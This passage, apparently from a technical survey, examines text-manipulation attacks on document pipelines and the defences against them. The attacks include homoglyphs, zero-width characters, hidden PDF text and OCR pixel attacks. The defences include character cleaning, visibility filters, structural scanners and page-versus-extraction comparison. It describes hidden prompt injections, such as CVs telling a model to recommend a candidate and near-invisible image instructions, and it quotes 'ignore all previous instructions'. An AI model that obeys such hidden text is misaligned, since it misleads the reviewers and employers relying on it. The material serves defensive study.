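Real Cyrillic and Greek text is a more serious problem. A table that replaces Cyrillic р, о and с with Latin p, o and c, but has no entry for т, would turn the Russian word рост (growth) into three Latin letters and one Cyrillic one. A classifier trained on Russian would no longer recognise it, and a later script check would flag it as suspicious. In a physics paper, the table could also change Greek ν, a common symbol for frequency, into v, a common symbol for speed.

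A cleaner could avoid much of this damage by replacing lookalikes only in words that mix scripts. Russian words and isolated Greek symbols would then stay as they are.

### Words that mix scripts

Technical Standard 39 also defines a mixed-script check. Every character has a list of scripts it can belong to, and a word passes if at least one script is on every character's list. Digits and most punctuation belong to all scripts, so they never cause a failure.

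The standard illustrates the check with "Circle". The Latin word passes, and a version with three Cyrillic letters fails. But a version written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes passes, and so does "Circ1e", with a digit in place of the l. The check would also miss "cop" written in Cyrillic letters, and because that string is a real Russian word, the string alone doesn't show which word was intended.

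The standard describes a further check for words in one script that have a lookalike in another. It would catch the Cyrillic "cop", but it would also flag many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words, including "circle". The consortium suggests that a browser could use context, warning about the Cyrillic version of "circle" before .com but accepting it before a Cyrillic ending. In a document, a single Cyrillic word in an English sentence is unusual, though it could be a quotation.

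Some legitimate names mix scripts on purpose, such as the standard's examples Toys-Я-Us and Teχ, and Japanese text routinely combines Latin letters with three Japanese scripts. The standard therefore defines several levels of strictness. One middle level accepts Latin with most other widely used scripts but not with Cyrillic or Greek, which supply many of the best lookalikes. This level would allow ordinary Japanese text but flag both "[U+0430]ttack" and the legitimate name Toys-Я-Us.

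### Cleaning tested on nine detectors

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors of AI-written text on two collections, RAID and DetectRL, using 2,160 original texts from each. Earlier studies usually altered only the machine-written texts, but Shill and Nandi made the same changes to the human texts, because honest writers' texts can also contain invisible characters, for example from formatting. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and used that threshold throughout.

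This two-sided design changed the conclusions about several detectors. One of them, log-likelihood, measures how predictable a text is to a language model and treats predictable text as machine-written. Zero-width characters raised the share of machine-written RAID texts it caught from 21% to 95%, but it also flagged 98.5% of the human texts with the same characters. A one-sided test would show only the first result, which looks like a large improvement. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine text above a random human one, was 0.996 when only the machine texts were altered and 0.576 when both were (guessing would give 0.5).

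The detector probably reacts this way because a character that keeps recurring is easy to predict. The changes left no sequence of three original characters intact.

Other detectors also misclassified human writing as machine-generated. When zero-width characters were added to the human texts in RAID, log-rank, which resembles log-likelihood, flagged 81% of them, and Binoculars, which compares two language models, flagged 62%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of these texts with one underlying language model and 99.9% with another, even though the second was more accurate on unaltered text.

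Cleaning reduced log-likelihood's rate of false accusations from 0.985 to 0.010, the 1% that the threshold was meant to allow. The cleaner exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters. The rest differed from the originals only because NFKC had changed characters that were in the original text.

Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 lookalikes with the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. The table below shows the share of machine-written RAID texts each detector caught after cleaning, as a percentage of the share it caught before the texts were altered. Each range covers the nine detectors.

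| Change | Small table | Full list | Small table and removal of extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 100% | 100–102% | 99–100% |
| Homoglyphs | 86–104% | 80–105% | 86–103% |
| Extra spaces | 0–92% | 92–101% | 90–100% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

A high recovery percentage doesn't mean the detector is good. Log-likelihood caught only 21% of unaltered machine-generated texts, so full recovery brings it back to 21%.

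Shill and Nandi conclude that a larger table is worse, but they combine results from two collections. On DetectRL, the full list reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the small table only 61.8%. On RAID, the full list did not fully restore detection and raised false accusations for four detectors. But there the full list reversed 99.9% of the substituted characters and the small table 99.3%, so the full list had almost no extra lookalikes to repair. With homoglyphs on RAID, the full list gave lower detection than the small table for four detectors, slightly higher for three and the same for two.

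The full list did harm for two reasons. It converts many characters to the same letter, so a lookalike capital I becomes a lowercase l, and "In" becomes "ln". Running NFKC first wouldn't prevent this for the Greek and Cyrillic lookalikes in RAID, since NFKC leaves them unchanged. The full list also rewrote 15.3% of the unaltered texts, compared with 2.8% for the small table. Many of these changes probably affected ordinary characters such as curly quotation marks. Any such change can shift an unaltered text's score, and a threshold set at 1% allows few errors.

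The full list may not have caused all four increases in false accusations. The version of the cleaner that used the list also repaired extra spaces, which suggests that it collapsed them. One of the four detectors, a RoBERTa-based classifier, also made more false accusations when the cleaner combined the small table with the removal of extra spaces.

The small table succeeds on RAID partly because it covers nearly all the lookalikes that RAID uses. On DetectRL it missed 38.2% of the substituted characters, and detection recovered to between 16% and 91% of its original level. It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from missing table entries, since DetectRL's homoglyph attack also replaces words. Shill and Nandi recommend matching the table to the expected attack, but a service can't know in advance which lookalikes an attacker will choose.

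Cleaning doesn't help against visible rewording because there are no altered characters to reverse. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each RAID text with synonyms, the share of machine texts that Binoculars detected fell from 74% to 30%.

### Cleaning in training and in use

A developer can clean the texts used to train a detector, the texts it later receives, or both. Mady and colleagues tested every combination with a detector based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. They used 672,000 RAID texts whose labels they never saw. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector caught at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. "All texts" includes unaltered texts and eleven kinds of alteration.

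| Training texts | Texts in use | Unaltered texts caught | All texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.44% | 94.52% |
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 95.28% | 79.48% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.57% |

Cleaning only the training texts gave the worst results. RAID contains several altered copies of each text, and cleaning turns the copies with homoglyphs, zero-width characters or extra spaces back into the original. The developer's software then discards them as duplicates, which removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts. The detector was therefore never trained on altered characters, and in use it caught only 11.05% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces.

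Training on uncleaned texts raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%, much as altered examples helped the spam filter in the study by Salman and colleagues. Also cleaning the text at the time of use raised both to 96.98%, the same rate as for unaltered text. Mady and colleagues present this as a rise from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, but both the training data and the cleaning differ between those results.

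When the detector cleaned its input, it mattered much less whether the training data had also been cleaned. The detector scored 96.57% when trained on uncleaned data and 94.52% when trained on cleaned data. Three training runs of a single set-up differed by as much as 10.68 points, so this gap could be due to chance. Cleaning only the training data lowered the score by about 15 points. That loss is less likely to be due to chance, especially as a second version of the detector showed a similar one.

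On two other collections with no altered characters, cleaning during use made no measurable difference. This is reassuring for English, the only language in the study. However, the cleaner was too aggressive for general use because it deleted every joiner and removed accents, which would make the surnames Peña and Pena identical.

### Deleting, mapping, flagging and rejecting

A system that finds a suspicious character can delete it, map it to another character, flag it or reject the whole text.

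| Response | Result for "[U+0430]ttack" | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "ttack" | Persian, Sinhala and emoji can lose characters they need |
| Map | "attack" | Russian words, Greek symbols and some names can change |
| Flag | The same text with a warning | Innocent people may come under suspicion |
| Reject | No text | Valid names and documents may be refused |

Deletion is suitable for most invisible characters in English but not for homoglyphs. Mapping recovers the word, which is what a classifier needs.

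For usernames, paultendo recommends rejecting lookalikes instead of silently mapping them. Someone whose username is refused can choose another, but an author can't simply remove the Greek letters from an equation. The Unicode Consortium suggests letting the person appeal a refusal. For existing identifiers, it treats a suspicious character as one of several factors in deciding whether to warn the user.

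Mapping and flagging work well together for documents. A spam filter that maps every lookalike without recording the changes can read the message but loses the evidence that somebody disguised it. Shill and Nandi cite a 2025 detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that keeps this evidence by giving a classifier the difference between the original and cleaned text. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because formatting tools and other languages can also produce it. Dilworth expects these attacks to remain practical mainly on platforms that accept many languages, which have good reasons to keep other scripts and invisible characters.

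Character cleaning can't repair a remapped font or a false ToUnicode map, because the extracted text may contain only ordinary Latin letters. In those cases, the extracted text has to be compared with the visible page, for example using OCR.

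## Tests of OCR, file scanning and visibility filters

A PDF can show "SAFE" on the page but give a text extractor the word "FRAUD". A character cleaner has nothing to repair, because "FRAUD" is made of ordinary characters. Extraction also discards the evidence of tampering. *CrackedPDFs* points out, for hidden instructions, that converting a PDF to a string removes the positions, fonts and drawing settings that hid the text.

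Checking the meaning of the string doesn't help much either. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) points out that a filter that detects instructions to a language model can't distinguish hidden instructions from visible ones. Murray's paper would trigger such a filter because it openly quotes many such instructions.

A repair therefore requires the PDF itself. Software can read an image of the page, remove text that isn't visible on the page, inspect the file for suspicious structures, or extract the text in two ways and compare the results.

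### Reading the page image

OCR software works from a picture of each page. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how Tesseract, a widely used open-source program, turns that picture into text. Tesseract finds the regions that contain text, cuts them into lines and passes each line to a neural network, which returns the most probable sequence of characters. The English network studied in the paper can output 111 different characters. A network limited to English characters cannot output Cyrillic а, so it should return Latin a for both letters.

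Eisenhofer and colleagues tested OCR against their reviewer-assignment attack by replacing pdftotext with Tesseract. Homoglyphs and hidden boxes failed completely. Visible changes, such as synonyms and added references, worked as well as before because OCR extracts the text that appears on the page. The team suggests checking bibliography entries against online databases, but at least 25 of the 30 references in its standard attack were real publications and would pass.

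OCR took an average of 56 seconds per paper, 400 times as long as pdftotext, which took 0.14 seconds. Processing 10,000 submissions one at a time would take six and a half days with OCR and 23 minutes with pdftotext. OCR would be practical for a conference, especially one that divided the work among several computers, but probably not for an email service that checks millions of attachments a day.

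Luo and colleagues found that OCR-based systems resisted their remapped fonts, so they also recommend working from the rendered page when security matters. This protects a service only while it uses images, and Gemini's website apparently stopped doing so at some point between 80 and 120 pages.

### Errors in OCR

OCR can misread an honest page. The usual measure is the character error rate:

CER = (S + I + D) / N

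S is the number of characters replaced, I the number inserted, D the number deleted and N the number in the correct text. If OCR reads "reviewing" as "revievving", it has replaced the w with a v and inserted a second v. That makes two errors in nine characters, or 22%. A word counter would then miss the stem "review", just as it would after a homoglyph swap.

Many services now use vision-language models, which combine an image reader with a language model, instead of traditional OCR, and these models make a different kind of error. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, found that they often correct what they read, so "prbolem" may become "problem". The team tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered. The table gives English results for five of the systems. The middle column shows the largest rise in word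 error rate caused by any of three kinds of alteration, and the last shows the share of scrambled words that the system silently restored.

| System | Rise in word error rate (percentage points) | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.23 | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.72 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65 | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.29 | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 3.42 | 58.63% |

The result for Gemini-3-Flash excludes 44 of the 500 English pages, because the comparison covers only pages that a system processed successfully in every version. Some models also made more mistakes on unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose to 7.3 times its normal level.

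Silent correction could help a classifier, since a model that turns "reveiwing" back into "reviewing" undoes a visible edit that Tesseract would preserve. But it is a problem for legal or medical records, where the exact wording matters. It also makes a vision-language model poorly suited to checking a PDF's text against its page, because every typing error the model corrects looks like a discrepancy.

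### Attacks on image readers

An attacker can also alter the image. Song and Shmatikov made small changes to the pixels of printed words so that Tesseract read them as their opposites, such as "hire" as "fire". They tried 120 pairs of words in 16 fonts and, in most fonts, succeeded with over 90% of the words. In another test, they altered images of 250 film reviews that a classifier had labelled correctly as positive or negative. The classifier's accuracy was 5% on the text Tesseract read from the altered images.

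These attacks required complete access to Tesseract's network, which is public. Song and Shmatikov list transfer to other systems as a limitation. Printing and scanning a page generally defeated the attacks, because changes large enough to survive the process made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried the harder task of attacking a newer model, DeepSeek-OCR, using only the text it returned. Their program makes random changes to the whole image, measures how the output changes and adjusts the image in the more damaging direction. On some demonstration pages the model repeated itself, stopped early or revealed part of its instructions. But none of the nine pages in the formal pilot met the team's criterion for success, which was that the output have almost nothing in common with the correct text. This criterion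 is strict and would exclude a changed invoice total, which would do serious harm but barely alter the text as a whole. The team also failed to make the model return text they had chosen.

Some OCR models may be harder to fool when they see the whole page. *AIRRI* (2026) tested small pixel changes on GOT-OCR, a vision-language model designed for full pages. When the model received a single altered line, its character error rate was about 19%, compared with 4 to 6% for the traditional programs Tesseract and EasyOCR. When it received the whole page, its error rate stayed near zero. The paper attributes this low rate to the surrounding context, although a page-wide average may also hide errors in one line.

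Other attacks do not require calculating pixel changes. *ArmorOCR* (2026) collects images of text that people can read easily but current models overlook or misread, and reports that special training reduces these failures.

Image readers can also detect text that people can't see. Murray found that Tesseract could read letters one shade away from white on a white background. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, exploited the same difference by writing instructions on photographs in colours close to the background. Their best nearly invisible version controlled the output of GPT-4-turbo in up to 64% of attempts. GPT-4-turbo is an old model and the images were not documents, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person saw everything in an image.

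OCR output may need character cleaning too. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) trained an OCR program to add a zero-width character whenever it saw a small mark near the letter a. They report about 90% success, but this score averages the share of marks that triggered the character with the accuracy of the remaining text. A program with no such training scores close to 50%. If the remaining text was perfectly accurate, a score of 90% means about 80% of the marks triggered the character. The attacker must supply the OCR program or corrupt its training data, so this is mainly a risk for organisations that download models from strangers.

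### Filtering text that should be invisible

A visibility filter extracts text in the ordinary way but drops letters that a reader couldn't see. For each piece of text, it checks properties such as size, colour, position and whether its layer is switched off. This takes much less computation than OCR because the filter doesn't have to recognise shapes.

Liu and Ming examined the filters in OpenDataLoader, the only publicly available extractor in their study that advertises protection against hidden instructions. The table shows how the configuration they tested handled the 11 methods of hiding text.

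| Dropped | Returned as ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Text of almost no size | Text that the viewer is told not to paint |
| Text with no height | Text used only as a mask |
| Text in a layer that is switched off | White text on white |
| | Fully transparent text |
| | Text beyond the edge of the page |
| | Text outside the visible part of a region |
| | Text under an opaque shape |
| | Text squeezed to almost no width |

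The filters caught 3 of the 11 methods and missed white text, which is among the easiest to use. They also missed a false ToUnicode map and two of the three methods that store text out of order. A better visibility filter would not catch those either, because every word on the page is visible and only the extracted text is wrong.

Hidden text can also work better when it is short. In Liu and Ming's tests, Kimi K2.6 mostly ignored whole hidden paragraphs, but the same hiding methods often worked when the hidden text was a few characters added to the end of a visible code. Liu and Ming attribute this to a filter that works on whole chunks of text, so a short addition to a legitimate line gets through.

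Different extractors drop different text, so checking a file with one program can miss hidden text that another will read. Murray notes that pdftotext leaves out switched-off layers and text placed outside the page's outermost boundary, while ChatGPT could still read both in August 2025.

Liu and Ming measured how much hidden text the filters caught, but not how much legitimate text they removed. Such removal matters most for scanned documents, because their only extractable text is usually an invisible layer.

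### Scanning the file's structure

A structural scanner checks a file for the features used to deceive readers or software, rather than for the deceptive text itself. Liu and Ming wrote one that reads a PDF's fonts, layers, replacement text and drawing commands, and applies a rule for each of their 25 deception methods. It averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the same papers and reading them with Tesseract took over 20 seconds each on the same computer.

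As expected, every rule detected the test file it was written for. In a slightly more independent test, the scanner flagged five of seven samples from an open-source toolkit for hiding instructions in PDFs. It missed instructions in metadata and in zero-width characters, which it was not designed to find.

Liu and Ming then ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers from security and AI conferences. A "high-confidence" alarm means that the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches one of the 25 methods, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

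| Kind of structure | Web: any alarm | Web: high confidence | Papers: any alarm | Papers: high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations that override visible text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Text out of order | 1.53% | 0.00% | 3.08% | 0.00% |
| Fonts with missing data | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

Fonts caused most of the alarms on academic papers because LaTeX and related software often embed Type 3 and other fonts without a reliable ToUnicode map. An attacker can exploit a missing or unreliable map, so the scanner flags these fonts regardless of their source.

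Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the high-confidence font alarms by hand and found them all harmless. With so small a sample, attacks could still make up nearly 10% of such alarms. A conference that rejected every flagged file would turn away about one paper in 15, nearly all of them from honest authors. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine further.

Liu and Ming attribute the alarms for out-of-order text to ordinary columns and tables. The alarm rates for overriding declarations were low, but they could be higher in a library of carefully tagged, accessible PDFs, which would contain far more replacement text than a random collection from the web.

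The reviewers who accepted Liu and Ming's paper for a security conference objected that the scanner's rules are rigid. An operator can't adjust its sensitivity, as they could with a detector that returns a score.

### Learning to recognise hidden instructions

CrackedPDFs tests several trained detectors, which do return a score. The benchmark contains 29,322 one-page PDFs made from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos and lecture handouts. A program inserted a hidden instruction into 9,774 of the files by placing it off the page, making it white or tiny, or using a similar method. The other 19,548 are harmless. They include control versions made from the same base documents as the altered files, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising a document or how it was generated. The split between training and test data keeps all versions of a base document together.

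The test set had 973 files with hidden instructions and 1,946 harmless ones. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden instructions caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a model that checks extracted text for instructions | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression on the file's structure | 0.502 |
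| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the file's structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and extracted text | 0.960 |
| Word weights from extracted text | 1.000 |

A third of the files contain instructions, so flagging every file would score 0.5. Logistic regression did no better than that, and PromptGuard did worse because it found only a quarter of the instructions.

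The perfect score in the last row is misleading because the word-weight detector relied partly on fixed markers that the hiding program wrapped around each instruction. A real attacker would not include these markers. The hybrid detector received text with the markers removed, and retraining it on shuffled labels lowered its score to 0.500. This is good evidence that it had originally learned something about the hidden text.

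The hybrid missed 2 of the 973 instructions and raised false alarms on 78 harmless files, or 4% of them. The published accuracy on matched pairs implies that all or nearly all of the false alarms were on the control versions, where the false-alarm rate was about 8%. The detector scored the altered file higher than its control in all 973 pairs, but a real service receives one file at a time and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold.

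Performance also depended on whether the detector had seen the hiding method in training. In a test that left a family of attacks out of training, the detector ranked files with acrostics correctly in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The benchmark has no scans, no documents from real organisations and no attackers who adapt to the detector. It also covers only hidden instructions, so it doesn't measure how well these methods would find hidden keywords or a false invoice total.

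### Comparing the extracted text with the page

The most direct repair is to extract the text from the file, read the page by OCR and look for differences. Murray's PhantomLint does this for hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages:

1. Divide the extracted text into blocks.
2. Search each block for passages similar to ten suspicious phrases, such as "give a positive review".
3. For a suspicious block, make an image of the part of the page it occupies and read the image with Tesseract.
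4. List the words that are in the extracted text but not in the OCR result.
5. Raise an alarm if those words overlap with the suspicious passage.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text, so a new hiding method needs no new rule. Murray also blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, so Tesseract doesn't read nearly white letters that a person would miss.

PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray constructed, which covered nine ways of hiding text. The malicious-font test used a font that draws every letter as a blank. The comparison should also work for a font that displays other words, but the test didn't include one.

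Murray next ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. It flagged three, or 0.092%, and all three were false alarms caused by OCR errors. Two involved letters from other alphabets and one deliberately tiny type. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in papers they originally accepted, so either the authors had removed them from the published versions or the tool missed some.

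The third test used 119 real documents containing instructions, which were hidden in 113 and visible in 6. PhantomLint flagged all 113 and none of the 6. More than half of the 113 were CVs, almost all containing instructions for a model to recommend the candidate. But Murray found most of these documents by searching the web for common phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well PhantomLint detects instructions with unusual wording.

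PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. Eisenhofer and colleagues needed 56 seconds to read a whole paper by OCR, though on a different computer. PhantomLint probably spent most of its time searching for suspicious phrases, since few papers contain any.

The design also leaves gaps for other kinds of attack. Suppose an author attaches the alternative text "cipher network" to the word "that" in the sample sentence, and OCR misreads one word:

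| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| OCR of the page | This paper shows that revievving is attackable |
| Text extraction | This paper shows cipher network reviewing is attackable |

PhantomLint would never make this comparison, because "cipher network" doesn't resemble an instruction. A tool that compared every block would find three differences: "cipher" in place of "that", the extra word "network", and the two spellings of "reviewing". The first two come from the attack and the third from OCR.

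Software that looks only for extra words in the extracted text misses words that have been removed. If empty alternative text removes "attackable", every extracted word still appears on the page, so the software must also look for words on the page that are missing from the extracted text. It must compare word order too, because "Smith Reject Jones Accept" has the same words as the table that pairs Smith with Accept.

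### Choosing a threshold

Because OCR makes mistakes, a tool that compares all the text has to tolerate some differences. In the example, three differences in a seven-word sentence come to 43%. Without the attack, the single OCR error would give 14%, so a threshold of 25% would separate the two cases.

A whole paper is harder to check. Consider a paper of 7,649 words, the average in the study by Eisenhofer and colleagues, with either 9 words altered, as in their smallest attack, or 704, which is typical of an attack to select a reviewer. Suppose OCR misreads 1% of the words in a paper that is mostly prose and 6% in one full of formulas. The altered papers in this table are mostly prose.

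| Paper | Words that differ | Alarm at 0.5% | Alarm at 5% | Alarm at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, mostly prose | 1.0% | Yes | No | No |
| Honest, many formulas | 6.0% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 words altered | 1.1% | Yes | No | No |
| 704 words altered | 10.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 8% catches the large attack with no false alarms here, but misses the small one. Lowering it to 5% adds a false alarm and catches nothing new. A threshold of 0.5% catches both attacks but also flags every honest author.

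Comparing one paragraph at a time makes small attacks easier to detect. Nine altered words in a 100-word paragraph raise its difference by 9 percentage points. If the attacker spreads them over nine such paragraphs, each paragraph's difference rises by only one point. Smaller blocks also produce more false alarms, because a single misread word is a larger share of the block.

The tool could instead ignore differences of one or two characters, which are often OCR errors. But it would then miss a change from "hire" to "fire" or from 1,000 to 7,000. For an invoice, it makes more sense to require exact matches on names, amounts and account numbers and allow small differences elsewhere.

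Liu and Ming define the goal in terms of claims instead of words. The extracted text should not add or contradict anything that matters to the task, or omit anything whose absence would change the result. This standard treats extracting "Drucker" from a visible "Druk-ker" as harmless, but not extracting "FRAUD" where the page shows "SAFE". They propose such a check but have not built one. Software or a person would have to judge which differences matter.

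### Combining the repairs by cost

Running a fast scanner first can limit OCR to the files it flags. At 0.3 seconds each, Liu and Ming's scanner would take 50 minutes to check 10,000 papers one after another, while OCR at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours. At the rates for academic papers, the scanner would flag at most 10% of the files, so running OCR only on those would take under six hours.

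Running OCR only on flagged files saves time, but it depends on the scanner flagging every dangerous file. A new hiding method that the scanner missed would also escape OCR. The organisers would have some chance of discovering it if they ran OCR on a random sample of the unflagged papers. Where one wrong word could be costly, as in a contract or a large payment, it is safer to run OCR on every page and have a person check any important difference. Character cleaning is fast enough to run on all text, including OCR output.

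Deleting all alternative text before extraction would stop hidden boxes, but blind readers would lose image descriptions and any heading that exists only as a drawing. Deleting ToUnicode maps would cause similar damage across whole documents, because many fonts have no other reliable record of their characters.

An organisation can avoid this harm by removing alternative text only from the copy it gives to a classifier or language model, and using OCR to recover words that exist only as drawings. The original file would still work with a screen reader, but it would also still contain the attack, so a blind reviewer could hear "FRAUD" where a sighted colleague sees "SAFE". Comparing the alternative text with the page before distributing the file would protect both readers, provided the software allows for legitimate differences such as image descriptions.
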